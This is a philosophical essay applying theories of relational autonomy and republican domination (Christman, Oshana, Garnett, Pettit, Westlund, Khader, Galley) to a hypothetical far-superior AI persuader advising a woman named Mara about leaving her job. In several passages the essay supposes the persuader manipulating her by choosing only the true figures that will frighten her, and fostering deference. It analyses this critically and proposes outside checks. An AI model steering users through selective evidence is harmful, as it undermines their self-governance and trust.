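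Christman's test concerns a desire's history. Baumann explains that a person must first be competent, which means that her beliefs and motives contain no manifest contradictions, that she does not gravely deceive herself and that she can carry out her intentions. Her desire is then authentic if she would not feel deeply alienated from it after sustained reflection on how she came to have it. She is alienated from a desire if she feels constrained by it and wants to be rid of it. Baumann imagines two very competitive people, Hanna and Peter, who may have had the same upbringing. When they reflect on how they became so competitive, Peter feels alienated from the trait and Hanna does not, so on Christman's account only Hanna's competitiveness is her own.

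Christman adds two safeguards. The first, a version of Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence, is that the influences on a person must not have damaged her ability to reflect in ways she would reject if she understood them. Christman's examples include denying someone all education, punishing her for being curious about other ways of living, and training her for a single role. As a check, he asks whether she could realistically imagine choosing differently if she came to value the alternative. The second is that her reflection must give the same result in a variety of circumstances.

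Christman's test is harder for a superior persuader to pass than Frankfurt's. Frankfurt's requires only that Mara be satisfied with her motives, while Christman's also requires that she remain comfortable with them once she knows what the persuader did. Suppose she decides to stay in her job, and then reads a full record of the persuader's planning. The persuader knew how many people regret staying too long in a safe job, but told her only how many new ventures fail, because it had worked out that this would frighten her. If she doesn't mind, because she would have asked about failures anyway, the decision is hers. If she comes to feel that her caution is something the persuader did to her, and wants to be rid of it, the decision is not hers, even though every figure was true. Her friend's advice could also fail this test. A persuader could make failure less likely by telling her at the start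 how it chose its evidence.

The test works poorly when someone's view of a desire differs from her view of its origins. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who endorses a desire but not the way someone forced her to develop it. Mara might be delighted that she left her job but furious about how the persuader got her to leave.

### Judging the change instead of its source

Some moral philosophers think it is usually a mistake to ask where a desire came from. They object to the assumption that influence from other people deserves more suspicion than what comes from within. They say that someone who goes through a large change should ask whether the change is good, which does not depend on whether it began inside or outside her.

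They would therefore reject Akhlaghi's objection to reasoning with someone about a transformative choice. One of his examples is Jack, who tries to persuade his girlfriend Jill to turn down a full scholarship to college. Most readers will side with Jill, but her wish to go to college also came from social influence, perhaps from her teachers or from a culture that values degrees. If Jack's influence is bad, the loss of an education that would benefit her is enough to explain why.

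These philosophers also reinterpret Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife. As Stoljar describes her, she buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and hardly forms any interests of her own. Perhaps her problem is that she has too few influences, mainly her husband, rather than that she is too open to influence. Friends who thought well of her could give her another view of herself, as feminist consciousness-raising groups did for many married women in the 1970s. If that is right, the best protection against a bad influence may be a better influence, and a persuader that kept silent out of respect for her autonomy would leave her with her husband's opinions.

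On this approach, Mara should ask whether leaving would be good for her and whether the persuader is a good influence. She does not have to attempt the hopeless task of sorting her motives by whether they began inside or outside her. But the approach was designed for friends, lovers and teachers, whom she knows and who may change as much as she does. How it applies to a persuader that talks to a million people and stays the same is less clear.

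The proposal also faces the problem of who decides whether the change is good. If Mara judges it afterwards, she will use values that the persuader may have altered. If someone else judges it, her own view may no longer count. Procedural theorists made their tests neutral about content partly to prevent this. They wanted to separate governing oneself from choosing correctly, so that a person could make a bad career move without giving others a licence to interfere. The proposal gives good grounds for doubting premise 1, but replacing the premise with it would mean judging what is good for Mara rather than whether she governs herself.

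### Brainwashing and the limit of the argument

The main objection to the argument from social formation is that it refutes only the view that autonomy requires a self free of influence. By step 3, some formation by others is compatible with autonomy, but it doesn't follow that a given influence is. Similarly, all healthy people eat, so eating is compatible with health, but it doesn't follow that an unfamiliar berry is safe to eat.

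If read carelessly, the argument would excuse brainwashing. A cult might cut a recruit off from her family, keep her awake for days and repeat its doctrine until she believed it. Its leader could then truthfully say that her earlier beliefs had come from other people too. An upbringing without such methods can also damage autonomy. In Susan Wolf's example, JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, grows up admiring his father and adopts his values completely. Wolf argues that JoJo is neither free nor morally responsible, because his upbringing has undermined his capacity to tell right from wrong. All parents shape their children, but that does not make JoJo autonomous.

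The objection matters for the abstention claim because premise 2 concerns cases where one party is far more persuasive than the other. The influence Mara's parents had on her is not evidence that she can govern herself while talking to something that can sway her so much.

Relational theorists can reply that they never treated all influence as acceptable. According to an explanation of the theory from Carnegie Mellon University, it aims to show that people can depend on others and still direct their own lives, and to recognise that some relationships promote autonomy and others don't. Friedman says that families and communities can give people role models and self-confidence, or can hamper their ability to reflect. Meyers describes skills that an oppressive upbringing damages, and under Christman's test, a desire acquired through brainwashing is not a person's own. Nedelsky describes relations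 as the source of autonomy but allows that they can also threaten it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes ideal autonomy as freedom from "manipulative, self-distorting influences", which is a much narrower demand than freedom from influence.

This is a fair answer to the charge of excusing brainwashing, but it makes the relational case depend on how well the tests separate good influences from bad ones. Paul Benson argues that Christman's test fails when an influence goes deep enough. He describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her studies and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", and spends a lot of time and money on her appearance. She has so thoroughly absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her looks that she probably wouldn't have resisted it even if she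 had watched it taking hold. Christman's original test was whether a person would have resisted, so her desire counts as authentic.

Christman's later test, which asks about alienation, may have the same difficulty. If a persuader had worked on Mara since her teens, it might have formed both her caution about jobs and the standards by which she would judge how she became cautious. She could then read the full record and not feel alienated. Procedural independence is supposed to catch such cases, but for Christman an inability to reflect counts against her autonomy only if she would feel alienated from it, and the persuader may have influenced that feeling too. Benson and Andrea Westlund respond by asking whether a person can answer for her choices. Other theorists make a person's social position part of autonomy itself, which Christman opposes.

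## Accounts of autonomy that turn on who holds power

Friedman, Meyers and Christman judge whether a person is autonomous by how she reflects and what she cares about. Other relational theorists object that this ignores who has power over her. They think a person can reflect well, have no complaints and still lack autonomy because of her position relative to someone else. These theorists have more reason to worry about a far superior persuader, but their worry does not directly imply the abstention claim.

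### Control over one's own life

Oshana's claim that a slave lacks autonomy comes from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls her "social-relational" account. It requires de facto power and authority over the important affairs of one's life, meaning actual control, regardless of how the person feels about her situation. Oshana would deny that a serf is autonomous if his lord controls the general and routine aspects of his life, even if the serf has thought about this arrangement and is content with it. She says the same about the Deferential Wife, who she thinks lacks autonomy because she is subservient, not because she wants to be. In another of Oshana's examples, a woman living under the Taliban may not support herself, travel without a male relative or have a say in her daughters' schooling, so she can pursue her plans for her life only as long as someone else allows it.

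Oshana's account can also count people with odd desires as autonomous. A newly released prisoner who longs to go back to prison is autonomous, provided he is rationally competent, because nobody else controls his life any more. Oshana assesses a person's condition over time, which philosophers call global autonomy. Local autonomy concerns particular choices, and a slave may have some of it even though he has no control over his life as a whole.

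Unlike the serf, Mara can resign whenever she likes, and nobody will punish her for it. A persuader that sways one decision, even a big one, doesn't take over her life. It would if she habitually did whatever it recommended about her money, children and friends. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, quotes Oshana's view that someone who "abdicates his choices is not fully autonomous", even if he is still capable of choosing.

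In Joseph Raz's best-known example, a woman lives alone on a desert island where a wild animal hounds her. Raz argues that she cannot be autonomous because her options are so severely limited. The example suggests that a lack of worthwhile options can destroy autonomy even if nobody has power over the person. It gives little support to premise 2, since Mara is as free to resign after hearing how many new ventures fail as she was before. The persuader would in effect reduce her options only if it kept one from her, for example by never mentioning that her employer offers a year's unpaid leave.

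### Resistance to other people's wills

In *The autonomous life*, Michael Garnett (2014) proposes a "pure social view", on which a person is autonomous to the extent that other people find it difficult to subject her to their wills. He leaves options out of the definition, but thinks his disagreement with Raz is largely about words, because he uses "freedom" for the broader good that includes options.

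Garnett starts from the idea that getting someone to do something comes in degrees. The more one person's action raises the likelihood of another's, the greater the degree to which the first person got the second to act. By this measure, the persuader's ability to get Mara to leave is much greater than her friend's.

But a person can get someone to do something without subjecting her to his will. If he changes her options, for example by threatening her, he subjects her to his will only if the change makes it unreasonable for her to refuse. If he changes her preferences, he does so only if she would not endorse his intention and methods once she knew about them. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help him quit is not subject to the hypnotist's will, but he would be if the hypnotist also secretly gave him a desire to buy her book.

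Honest argument usually passes this test, because most people are happy for others to give them good reasons. Garnett's exception is a parent whose child is missing and who does not want anyone to convince her that the child is probably dead. On Garnett's view, someone who convinces her anyway subjects her to his will because she did not want to be convinced, even if his evidence is good and he is no cleverer than she is. Mara might welcome the persuader's information and still object to its plan to keep her in her job. If she is glad that she left but furious about how the persuader got her to leave, Christman's test gives no clear answer, but on Garnett's she was subject to the persuader's will.

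Garnett adds that Mara's endorsement doesn't count if it results from earlier subjection, so a persuader that had worked on her since her teens could not cite her approval in its defence. This is an advantage over Christman's test, which might count the values the persuader gave her as her own. But Garnett accepts that everyone is to some degree subject to the wills of parents and educators, so much ordinary approval may have the same flaw. Steven Weimer has accused Garnett of relying on the nonsocial idea of autonomy that he wants to replace. Garnett denies this in *Autonomy as Social Independence*, but the clause about endorsement does give some reason to suspect it, because it seems to depend on whether Mara's approval is really her own.

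Garnett concedes more to premise 1 than the theorists of social formation do. He says someone who could create a new identity from nothing would be more autonomous than the rest of us. But he thinks nobody can do this, and that it would mean giving up other goods, such as belonging to a community. He also thinks people don't need to do it, because autonomy requires only enough resistance to other wills, and people can have enough even though their parents influenced them.

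For Garnett, a person's autonomy depends on how easily others could control them, whether or not anyone tries. Someone who is easy to manipulate is not autonomous, even if nobody does it. He describes a man who has inherited a slave, has no interest in owning one, and mostly lets the slave do as he likes. The slave still lacks autonomy, because his master could start giving orders tomorrow with the law's support.

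### Pettit on power that nobody uses

Garnett takes this thought from republican political philosophy, whose best-known contemporary defender is Philip Pettit. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces it to ancient Rome, where a slave was unfree because he depended on his master's will, however much his master let him do. One party dominates another's choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it (usually by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresenting it through deception or manipulation, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An employer who could sack a worker for her political opinions may let her say what she likes at election time, but she then speaks with his permission, which Pettit does not count as freedom.

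Pettit writes about freedom rather than autonomy, but his account applies to Mara's situation. He thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it reaches a person's basic liberties, the choices that people in her society need to flourish. These include managing one's own affairs and entering contracts, so they cover a decision about a job. People need only enough protection to look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere.

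He does not discuss whether an AI could dominate anyone, but his definition of an agent is broad enough to include companies and town councils. An agent is any system that can reliably bring about some goal across a range of circumstances, guided by its representation of them. To dominate someone, the agent must also know that it has the power to interfere. If the persuader had no idea how much it could influence Mara, it could interfere in her choices but would not yet dominate her. The company that runs it might dominate her instead, once its staff had measured that influence.

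A common objection, pressed by Niko Kolodny, is that on this view everybody dominates everybody. Any group of strangers could join forces against Mara, so if the possibility of interference is enough for domination, she can never escape it. Pettit answers by distinguishing an existing agent that can interfere from the possibility that such an agent might come to exist. A persuader that nobody has built, or that cannot reach Mara, does not dominate her, though she may worry that it will one day.

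### Why silence leaves the power in place

Suppose the persuader is an assistant on Mara's phone that, out of respect for her, decides never to discuss her career. Her chance of leaving stays at 0.40. But the assistant could still move it to 0.10 or 0.90 next week, so she decides undisturbed only as long as it lets her. She is like the slave with the easy-going master. If the ability to sway her this much is the kind of power Pettit and Garnett have in mind, the assistant still has that power when it stays silent.

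This is a problem for the abstention claim, which requires the persuader to restrain itself. A defender can reply that silence does some good, and Pettit's view allows for this. He thinks we should be concerned both that others might use their power over us and that they have it at all. A dependable resolution to stay silent makes it far less likely that anyone will steer Mara's decision. But the persuader still has the power to do so, so abstention lowers a risk without restoring Mara's independence.

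An outside constraint that keeps the persuader silent, such as a law with real penalties or a design that the company cannot secretly alter, would take the power away. Someone who objects to domination could therefore support an enforced ban on superior persuaders while seeing much less value in a persuader's private decision to abstain. A ban is drastic, though, and there may be other ways to limit the power.

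The same reasoning counts against giving the persuader permission too easily. Telling Mara only the truth and wanting the best for her is not enough to justify letting it speak freely, because the slave's master may also be honest and kind. The fact that other people formed Mara's character doesn't justify it either, because the serf's mother formed his character, and that does not excuse his lord's power over him.

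Kolodny's own theory is more favorable to silence as a remedy. He thinks the basic wrong is being someone's inferior, which he calls subordination. It exists only when the parties register the difference in power, for example when the stronger party uses it or the weaker one submits to it. As Pettit reads him, a stronger party can presumably end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse his power. A brilliant human advocate might then end Mara's subordination by keeping quiet. But Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can stand in such a relationship, so his theory doesn't give an AI, or the company behind it, this reason to keep quiet.

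### Whether good reasons can dominate anyone

The power to persuade someone may differ from the power to interfere with her, though the two have looked the same so far. Pettit does not list giving reasons as a way to interfere. If someone truthfully tells Mara that the firm she wants to join is nearly bankrupt, he removes no option, attaches no penalty, and leaves her with a more accurate picture of her choice. However effective his argument is, he has not interfered with her, so his ability to make it is not a power to interfere.

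Pettit's phrase "at will" helps explain why. An adviser who can convince people only by giving them good reasons cannot convince them of whatever she likes. If the firm is sound, she has no good evidence that it is nearly bankrupt. What she can get Mara to believe depends on the facts, which she doesn't control.

Mara's persuader is not limited in this way. It can move her in either direction with the same facts about the job market. A balanced account of those facts would leave her with a particular view that the persuader could not choose, so most of its ability to move her must come from selecting which facts she hears. Telling her only about the ventures that failed distorts her understanding of one of her options, and Pettit counts manipulating someone's understanding of an option as interference. On that reading, the persuader has a power to interfere even though it never lies.

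Another reply applies even to a persuader that never distorts anything. A system that can argue this well can probably deceive just as well, and for Pettit, domination depends on what the system could do. If only its own preference for honesty prevents it from misleading Mara, it dominates her even while giving her excellent and balanced reasons. The domination comes from its unchecked ability to deceive her, so it would continue even if the system stopped arguing.

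Mara's friend could lie to her too, but she can check much of what he says, he would lose her trust if she caught him, and he can't sway her much anyway. Pettit does not think people need protection against every form of interference. He says that social norms, or just the prospect of being slighted or ostracised, can be enough to keep a more powerful person from using his power. This suggests a way to draw the line between the friend and the superior persuader. One can ask whether Mara's ordinary protections still work against the influence, rather than pick a probability above which influence becomes control. A large asymmetry matters because it may make those protections ineffective.

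### Checks on a persuader

If unchecked power is the problem, the remedy is checks that don't depend on the persuader's goodwill. Pettit gives law a central role because it defines people's basic liberties and gives them protection and a means of redress. Norms will restrain a chatbot less than they restrain people, because it can't be embarrassed. But the company that runs it has a reputation to lose, and its customers can sue.

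Some checks would narrow the range over which the persuader can move Mara. For example, a rule could require it to give her the failure rate for new ventures whenever it tells her how many people regret staying in safe jobs, and vice versa, with outside auditors able to test whether it complied. If the rule cut the persuader's range from 0.10–0.90 to 0.30–0.55, the width would fall from 0.80 to 0.25, not far above the friend's 0.15. Mara would still benefit from what the persuader knows. Preventing it from recording what frightens her might narrow the range further.

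Other checks would make the relationship easier to leave or to contest. Kolodny thinks inequalities of power are less objectionable when they are occasional, confined to certain contexts or easy to escape. An assistant would meet these conditions better if it could advise Mara on careers but not on marriage, and if she could replace it without losing anything, than if she consulted it about everything. A second adviser could show her what the first had left out, though this works less well if the same few companies supply all the advisers.

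Garnett adds that people can become harder to control. He imagines two schools that both teach pupils their teachers' beliefs. Enlightened College also trains its pupils to question those beliefs, while Indoctrination High prevents them from learning how. A graduate of Indoctrination High will almost certainly go on acting as his teachers intended. A graduate of Enlightened College may revise what she learned, so her teachers have made it only somewhat probable that she will act as they wanted, and they have less control over her. Mara might likewise be harder to sway if she had learned to ask which figures an adviser had left out.

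Such training has limits, because a persuader that knew about it could plan around it. Garnett says the traits worth caring about are those that protect people in the environments they actually live in. He sets aside "super-powered manipulators" because a trait that protects people against manipulators who do not exist has no practical interest. If such manipulators existed, different traits would become relevant, and legal limits on the manipulator might protect Mara more than any skill she could learn.

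### Perfectionism and paternalism

Many philosophers resist making a person's social position part of the definition of autonomy. Christman argued in 2004 that Oshana had built an ideal of equality into the concept, so that only an egalitarian political arrangement would be consistent with personal autonomy. Critics call this perfectionism, meaning that the theory favours one view of how people should live. On this theory, a woman who has thought hard about her life and chosen an obedient religious one does not govern herself. Christman sees no reason why her considered choice should count for less than anyone else's.

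Oshana can point out that she does not object to anyone's desires, since her released prisoner is autonomous even though he wants to go back. That answers part of the charge, but she still requires particular social conditions. Garnett has a better reply, which is that Christman's criticisms apply to accounts of local autonomy and not to accounts of a person's overall condition. A woman might make a fully autonomous choice to marry and move to a country where the law gives her fewer rights than men. Garnett says that others must respect her choice, even though it leads to a less autonomous life. Similarly, Mara might autonomously decide to let an AI run her affairs.

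Holroyd (2009) raised the related worry that social-relational theories permit paternalism. If a person's circumstances mean she isn't autonomous, respect for autonomy no longer gives others a reason not to override her choices.

In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) criticises theories that make autonomy depend on better social conditions than oppressed people have. These theories imply that oppressed people are less autonomous than those who dominate them, and so have a weaker claim to run their own lives. Khader describes Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, dresses expensively and makes herself agreeable because her colleagues and clients treat her better when she does. If reformers ended these practices for the sake of women's autonomy, Lydia might lose something that helps her career and that she has come to enjoy. Under a theory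 that counts new options as autonomy, this could still be a gain for her. Outsiders often overlook such losses, which is one reason to listen to the people who would suffer them.

Oshana replies that oppressive conditions, not a concept of autonomy, diminish people's autonomy. She also accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes needed to preserve a competent person's autonomy. Khader answers that philosophers choosing among several reasonable definitions should consider what will happen if people use each one. Natalie Stoljar argues that her theory calls for giving women the freedom to depart from oppressive norms, not for forcing them to use it. Khader doubts that this distinction can be maintained, because coercion is the best way to secure some opportunities. Compulsory vaccination, for example, is the best way to give everyone the opportunity to avoid rubella.

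Catriona Mackenzie tries to avoid the conflict by dividing autonomy into three dimensions. Self-determination is having the external opportunities to make and carry out important decisions, self-governance is having the skills, and self-authorisation is regarding oneself as entitled to do so. An assistant might affect each dimension differently. It could teach Mara to assess business plans while leaving her no more confident that the decision is hers to make, or it could leave all her options open while her ability to compare them declined. Mackenzie thinks reformers who distinguish the dimensions can supply whatever is missing without concluding that they may override anyone's will.

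Khader objects that this works only if self-governance takes priority over self-determination, and that Mackenzie needs to explain why it should if both are parts of autonomy. The demand is reasonable, and until Mackenzie meets it, the protection against paternalism is weaker than it looks. But Khader goes too far in suggesting that the only way to meet it is to make self-governance the true core of autonomy. Sight and physical fitness are both parts of health, and a doctor can refuse to sacrifice a patient's sight for her fitness without believing that sight is the true core of health.

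The objection would have strange consequences for the argument about persuasion. If everyone within reach of a superior persuader lacked autonomy, officials might claim a right to overrule anyone who had consulted one. The persuader could also argue that premise 3 no longer applied to Mara, since she had no autonomy to respect.

Theorists of power can avoid these results by applying the remedy to whoever holds the power. The serf's position is a reason to limit what his lord may do, not to let someone else make the serf's decisions. Similarly, Mara keeps the right to decide for herself, even if she decides badly on the persuader's advice, but the company loses the right to run the persuader without checks. Khader's point about hidden drawbacks still applies, because a rule against storing personal details would also make the assistant less useful to Mara, and the loss might be greatest for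 people who cannot afford any other adviser.

Walsh thinks procedural theorists can deal with oppression without building social ideals into autonomy if they look at a choice over time. They should ask whether the person was competent and able to reflect when she made the choice, and whether she still is. Someone can defer to another person autonomously if she meets these conditions when she begins deferring or as she continues. Garnett, an opponent of Walsh's view, wrote in 2023 that deferential wives live lives "not so much self-authored as ghost-written", even when they chose those lives autonomously. In Mara's case, Walsh would ask whether she understood what she was doing when she began to rely on the assistant, and whether she can still see the alternatives and relate them to her own values. If she can, Walsh would count her as autonomous, however much power the assistant has but does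 not use.

That verdict is compatible with Pettit's complaint. Khader argues that philosophers gain little by calling opportunities "autonomy", since they already have the word "opportunity". The same could be true of power, for which they have the word "domination". Mara's decision might be entirely her own while the company still has a power over her that nobody should have. This description gives officials no excuse to overrule her, and the case for limiting the persuader then does not depend on whether its influence leaves her autonomous.

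## Accounts of autonomy that turn on self-trust and answering for oneself

A person can stop taking her own judgement seriously even when nobody has power over her. Some relational theorists think this loss of self-trust is the main danger in an unequal relationship. They ask whether the weaker party still regards herself as a competent judge of her own life and as the person who has to answer for how she lives it.

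### The Deferential Wife

Hill's Deferential Wife defers to her husband about clothes, where to live, whom they entertain and when they have sex. He does not defer to her about other matters in return. When she does form an interest of her own, she ranks it below his.

The deferential wife passes Frankfurt's test because she wholeheartedly identifies with her desire to defer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Westlund's remark that she seems "so unambivalent about her subservient role". A wife who deferred just as often but resented it would do worse on the test, even though she would have kept more of her own point of view.

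Giving Hill's Deferential Wife more information might not help her. Susan Babbitt argues that even if the wife reasoned well, knew all the facts and vividly imagined the consequences of each choice, she would still choose deference, because she understands herself as inferior to men. Babbitt thinks only a conversion in the wife's sense of self would change this. If Babbitt is right, a persuader cannot show that it left someone autonomous just by proving that it told them everything. Hill himself thinks the wife lacks self-respect, because she does not treat herself as a moral equal.

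### Self-trust

Self-trust is confidence in one's own competence to judge and choose. Trudy Govier argued in 1993 that autonomy depends on it, because a person who reflects on her life must also be willing to rely on her conclusions. For that she needs a sense of her own competence and worth that she can keep when others criticise her. Govier considered women who had survived rape or incest, who tended to blame themselves and think less of their own judgement afterwards. She concluded that this undermined the reflection that autonomy requires.

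Much milder treatment can also damage self-trust. Carolyn McLeod (2002) describes Anna, who miscarried six weeks into a pregnancy and felt turmoil she could not put into words. People tell women in her position that a miscarriage was a blessing in disguise, or that losing a baby would have been worse. They may mean this kindly, but they treat the woman's grief as a mistake. McLeod thinks such a lack of sympathy helped make Anna feel incompetent to describe her own emotions.

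Unlike Govier, McLeod holds that self-trust supports autonomy only if it is justified, and it is not justified if a person overestimates her competence in the matter at hand. A man who wrongly believes that he can pick winning shares gains no autonomy from his confidence. Self-distrust is also unjustified if it comes from underestimating one's competence. So on McLeod's account, a person's autonomy depends partly on how good her judgement really is.

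### The physician's wife

Benson (1994) describes a woman who is excitable, imaginative and prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician whom she trusts, interprets her personality as psychological instability, or "hysteria", and treats her as if she were crazy. She becomes helpless and disoriented, and loses her sense of her own worth.

The husband may sincerely believe his diagnosis and want to help his wife. He is an expert, and the scientific establishment she trusts agrees with him, so she has good grounds for concluding that her own mind is unreliable. Because she accepts those grounds, she does not resist what is happening to her, so she passes Christman's original test of whether a person would have resisted. Benson argues that she lacks autonomy even though her critical faculties are intact, because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for her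 conduct when others make demands she considers appropriate.

Robert Allen defends theories like Christman's against this case in *Free Agency and Self-Esteem* (2008). He thinks the only self-esteem a free person needs is the capacity to evaluate herself by assessing the reasoning behind her choices according to her own standards. In his view, freedom has no social component, and someone who is alienated may still be free. Allen is right that a person can keep this capacity while feeling worthless. But Govier's point about reliance applies here, because the capacity is no use to the wife, who has come to believe that her own judgement is unreliable.

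A superior persuader could affect Mara in the same way. Suppose it politely corrects six real mistakes in her budget, and she decides that she is no good at making decisions. Her chance of leaving her job is still 0.40, so the persuader has had no effect on her by the measure that made premise 2 plausible. But on Benson's account, it may have damaged her autonomy. It might instead raise her chance of leaving to 0.90 with an argument that also makes her more confident in her ability to make such decisions. Theorists of self-trust would worry more about the first conversation, which suggests that the size of a persuader's effect on a choice is a poor guide to its effect on autonomy.

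### When the persuader is the better judge

The physician was wrong about his wife, but a far superior persuader might be right that its judgement is better than Mara's. Suppose they each predict whether a hundred new ventures will survive for two years, and she is right about 60 while it is right about 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 42, and the persuader will be right about 36 of those. If she always backed her own view when they disagreed, she would be wrong six times for every time she was right.

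On McLeod's condition, Mara should not trust herself much in this area. But the persuader has not made her a worse judge, since she already judged 60 ventures in 100 correctly before she met it. If she used to think she judged 80 correctly, it has corrected an overestimate. Following its forecasts also helps her get what she wants, so deferring in this way does not seem to reduce her autonomy. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley 2026) gives similar everyday examples, such as accepting a botanist's word about plants or a petrol station attendant's directions to the main road.

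Galley thinks that deference is more troubling when it concerns "identity-constituting" beliefs, those about matters that shape who a person is, such as morality, family and career. He imagines Jillian, a student who believes she should go to medical school only because her father believes it. He borrows Sarah McGrath's distinction between transparent evidence, which shows why a proposition is true, as a proof does, and opaque evidence, which doesn't. Students asked to prove a proposition in an exam have opaque evidence that it is true, since examiners rarely set false ones. Jillian's evidence is also opaque, so she has no reasons for going to medical school that she can reflect on, and she has not authored an important part of her life.

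The persuader's record is opaque evidence too. This is harmless when Mara wants to know whether a venture will survive, but her decision also depends on whether adventure is worth more to her than security. If she defers on that question, she will have no basis for deciding when her circumstances change and will have to ask again.

Someone who favours deference could answer that the persuader may also be better than Mara at predicting which life she would be glad to have chosen. That may be true, but its record on such predictions is harder to trust than its record on ventures, because a persuader that influences how she sees her new life can make its own prediction come true. Even a sound prediction does not settle her choice, because she may care more about keeping a promise to her present colleagues than about being glad.

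Warranted deference therefore reduces Mara's autonomy only slightly when it supplies facts for her decision, and more when it replaces her judgement of what matters to her. McLeod's condition supports her trust in that judgement, because being bad at forecasting is not evidence that she is bad at knowing what she values. If she concludes that it is, she underestimates herself. The physician's wife made a similar mistake when she let her husband's medical expertise settle whether she could judge anything at all.

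Deference that begins for good reasons may also continue out of habit. Walsh applies her test to a nun who takes a vow of obedience as a young adult. The nun can obey autonomously for the rest of her life, even if she never thinks leaving the convent is a good idea, as long as she still sees leaving as possible and obeys for ends of her own. By this standard, Mara's reliance on the persuader becomes a problem if it no longer occurs to her that she could ignore its advice.

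### Answering for one's commitments

Westlund puts less weight on confidence. She holds that an autonomous person is disposed to hold herself answerable to other people's criticism of the commitments that guide her actions. She imagines two fundamentalist women who accept a subordinate position. One will listen and respond to critics, even if they never convince her, but the other will not. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous, although the two women live the same way and believe the same things.

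Skill at argument is not enough for autonomy. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, says that a deeply deferential person may be able to examine objections and construct replies, but does not expect herself to do so. She hears a challenge to her way of life as a challenge to someone else. If a friend asked the Deferential Wife why she gave up her own plans, she might explain what her husband thinks and feel that the question was for him. But Westlund does not assume that every deferential wife is like this. Hill's character seems proud of her role, and a proud wife who would defend it on her own account and listen to the reply could be autonomous.

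*Commentaries on Catriona Mackenzie and Jacqui Poltera* (Benson, Christman and colleagues, 2011) also discusses Westlund's theory. Stoljar doubts that the two fundamentalist women differ in authenticity, since both regard their faith as essential to who they are. Westlund accepts this and concludes that a commitment can be authentic without being autonomous. A decision could therefore fit Mara's character perfectly without being one she governs.

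Benson argues that a person cannot hold herself answerable unless she regards herself as competent and worthy to answer. If he is right, the physician's wife has lost both her self-trust and her answerability. Westlund agrees that a severe lack of confidence could undermine autonomy, but adds that too much confidence could too, because an answerable person must be open to discovering that she cannot defend some of her commitments. James Rocha had suggested that her theory would count Clayton Bigsby as autonomous. Bigsby, a character in a Dave Chappelle comedy sketch, is a blind white supremacist who does not know that he is black and has written many books defending his views. Westlund replies that Bigsby is in the grip of his values, because he cannot consider that they might be mistaken. A persuader that left Mara unshakeably certain would damage her answerability, even if she could outargue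 everyone she knew.

### Borrowed reasons

Suppose the persuader talks Mara into leaving her job and gives her excellent reasons. When her brother asks how she will pay the rent if the new venture fails, she says that she has eight months' savings and that her old employer often rehires people. The persuader pointed out both facts, but that does not make her its mouthpiece. People learn most of their arguments from others, and a relational theorist can hardly object to that.

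The difference would show in how she responded if her brother told her that the employer had stopped rehiring last year. If she worked out whether she could still afford to go, or admitted that she had to think again, she would be answering for herself. If she said that the persuader must have allowed for that, she would be treating his point as one for the persuader to answer. Similarly, if the persuader reversed its advice tomorrow without explanation and she changed her mind at once without asking why, that would show she had been relying on its verdict and not on its reasons. Walsh takes a similar view of justifications that always fall back on another person's conclusions.

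A far superior persuader makes it harder to tell which Mara is doing. It might have foreseen her brother's objection and forty others and given her an answer to each, so nobody would see her run out of reasons. Westlund's theory still distinguishes between a Mara who would rethink her decision if an unexpected objection came up and one who would not, but her family may never be able to find out which she is. Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, discusses the ethical and epistemic problems that arise when a person's own experience of her autonomy conflicts with other people's assessment of it. That conflict seems likely here, because Mara will feel that she has thought of everything.

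An objection from Christman suggests a better use for the persuader. If answerability matters because it gives people good reasons for their convictions, he says, they could get the same benefit by answering to a machine programmed to ask the right questions. He meant this to show that Westlund's condition might not require relationships with other people. Westlund replies that an answerable person not only assesses reasons but also recognises what others may legitimately ask of her. On either view, and whether or not a machine could itself be answerable, the persuader could help Mara by raising objections and leaving her to answer them, instead of supplying her with replies.

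### Persuasion that ends in deference

Terry Price argued in 2020 that even rational persuasion can threaten autonomy. A persuader wants the other person to accept a particular conclusion, whereas a teacher may only want students to think about the subject. So persuasion may lead people to defer to the persuader's judgement when they should decide for themselves.

Galley disagrees. His example is a mother, Agnes, who wants her daughter Olivia to become a vegan. In one version, Agnes gives Olivia a pile of scientific evidence, doubting that Olivia will follow it but hoping it will convince her anyway. Galley calls the result "blunt deference". He denies that Agnes is engaged in rational persuasion, because a rational persuader expects the other person to appreciate how the reasons support the conclusion. In another version, Agnes does want Olivia to understand, but refuses to listen to her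 objections. Galley calls this "subtle deference". Because Olivia still has to use her own reason, he thinks Agnes leaves her rational autonomy intact but wrongs her by treating her as someone who can receive reasons but not give them. He says such a persuader has an "authoritative air". Olivia may also defer without understanding even though neither of them intended it. Galley calls this "inadvertent deference" and does not blame persuasion for it.

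Galley's conclusion depends heavily on defining persuasion by what the persuader intends and expects. On this definition, persuasion cannot aim at blunt deference, whatever its effect on the listener. He accepts that Olivia is worse off if she defers without understanding. He has therefore shown that a persuader can respect someone who ends up deferring to it, but not that her autonomy is safe.

Mara's persuader would also find it hard to claim that it acted inadvertently, because if it can predict that she will accept its conclusion without following the argument, it can't claim to expect her to follow it. By Galley's definition, it would then have to explain itself more clearly or stop. This gives the abstention claim some support, but only when the persuader foresees that Mara will agree without understanding. To avoid an authoritative air, it would also have to be open to learning from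 her. She may have little to teach it about new ventures, but she can tell it a good deal about what her present job is like and what she would miss.

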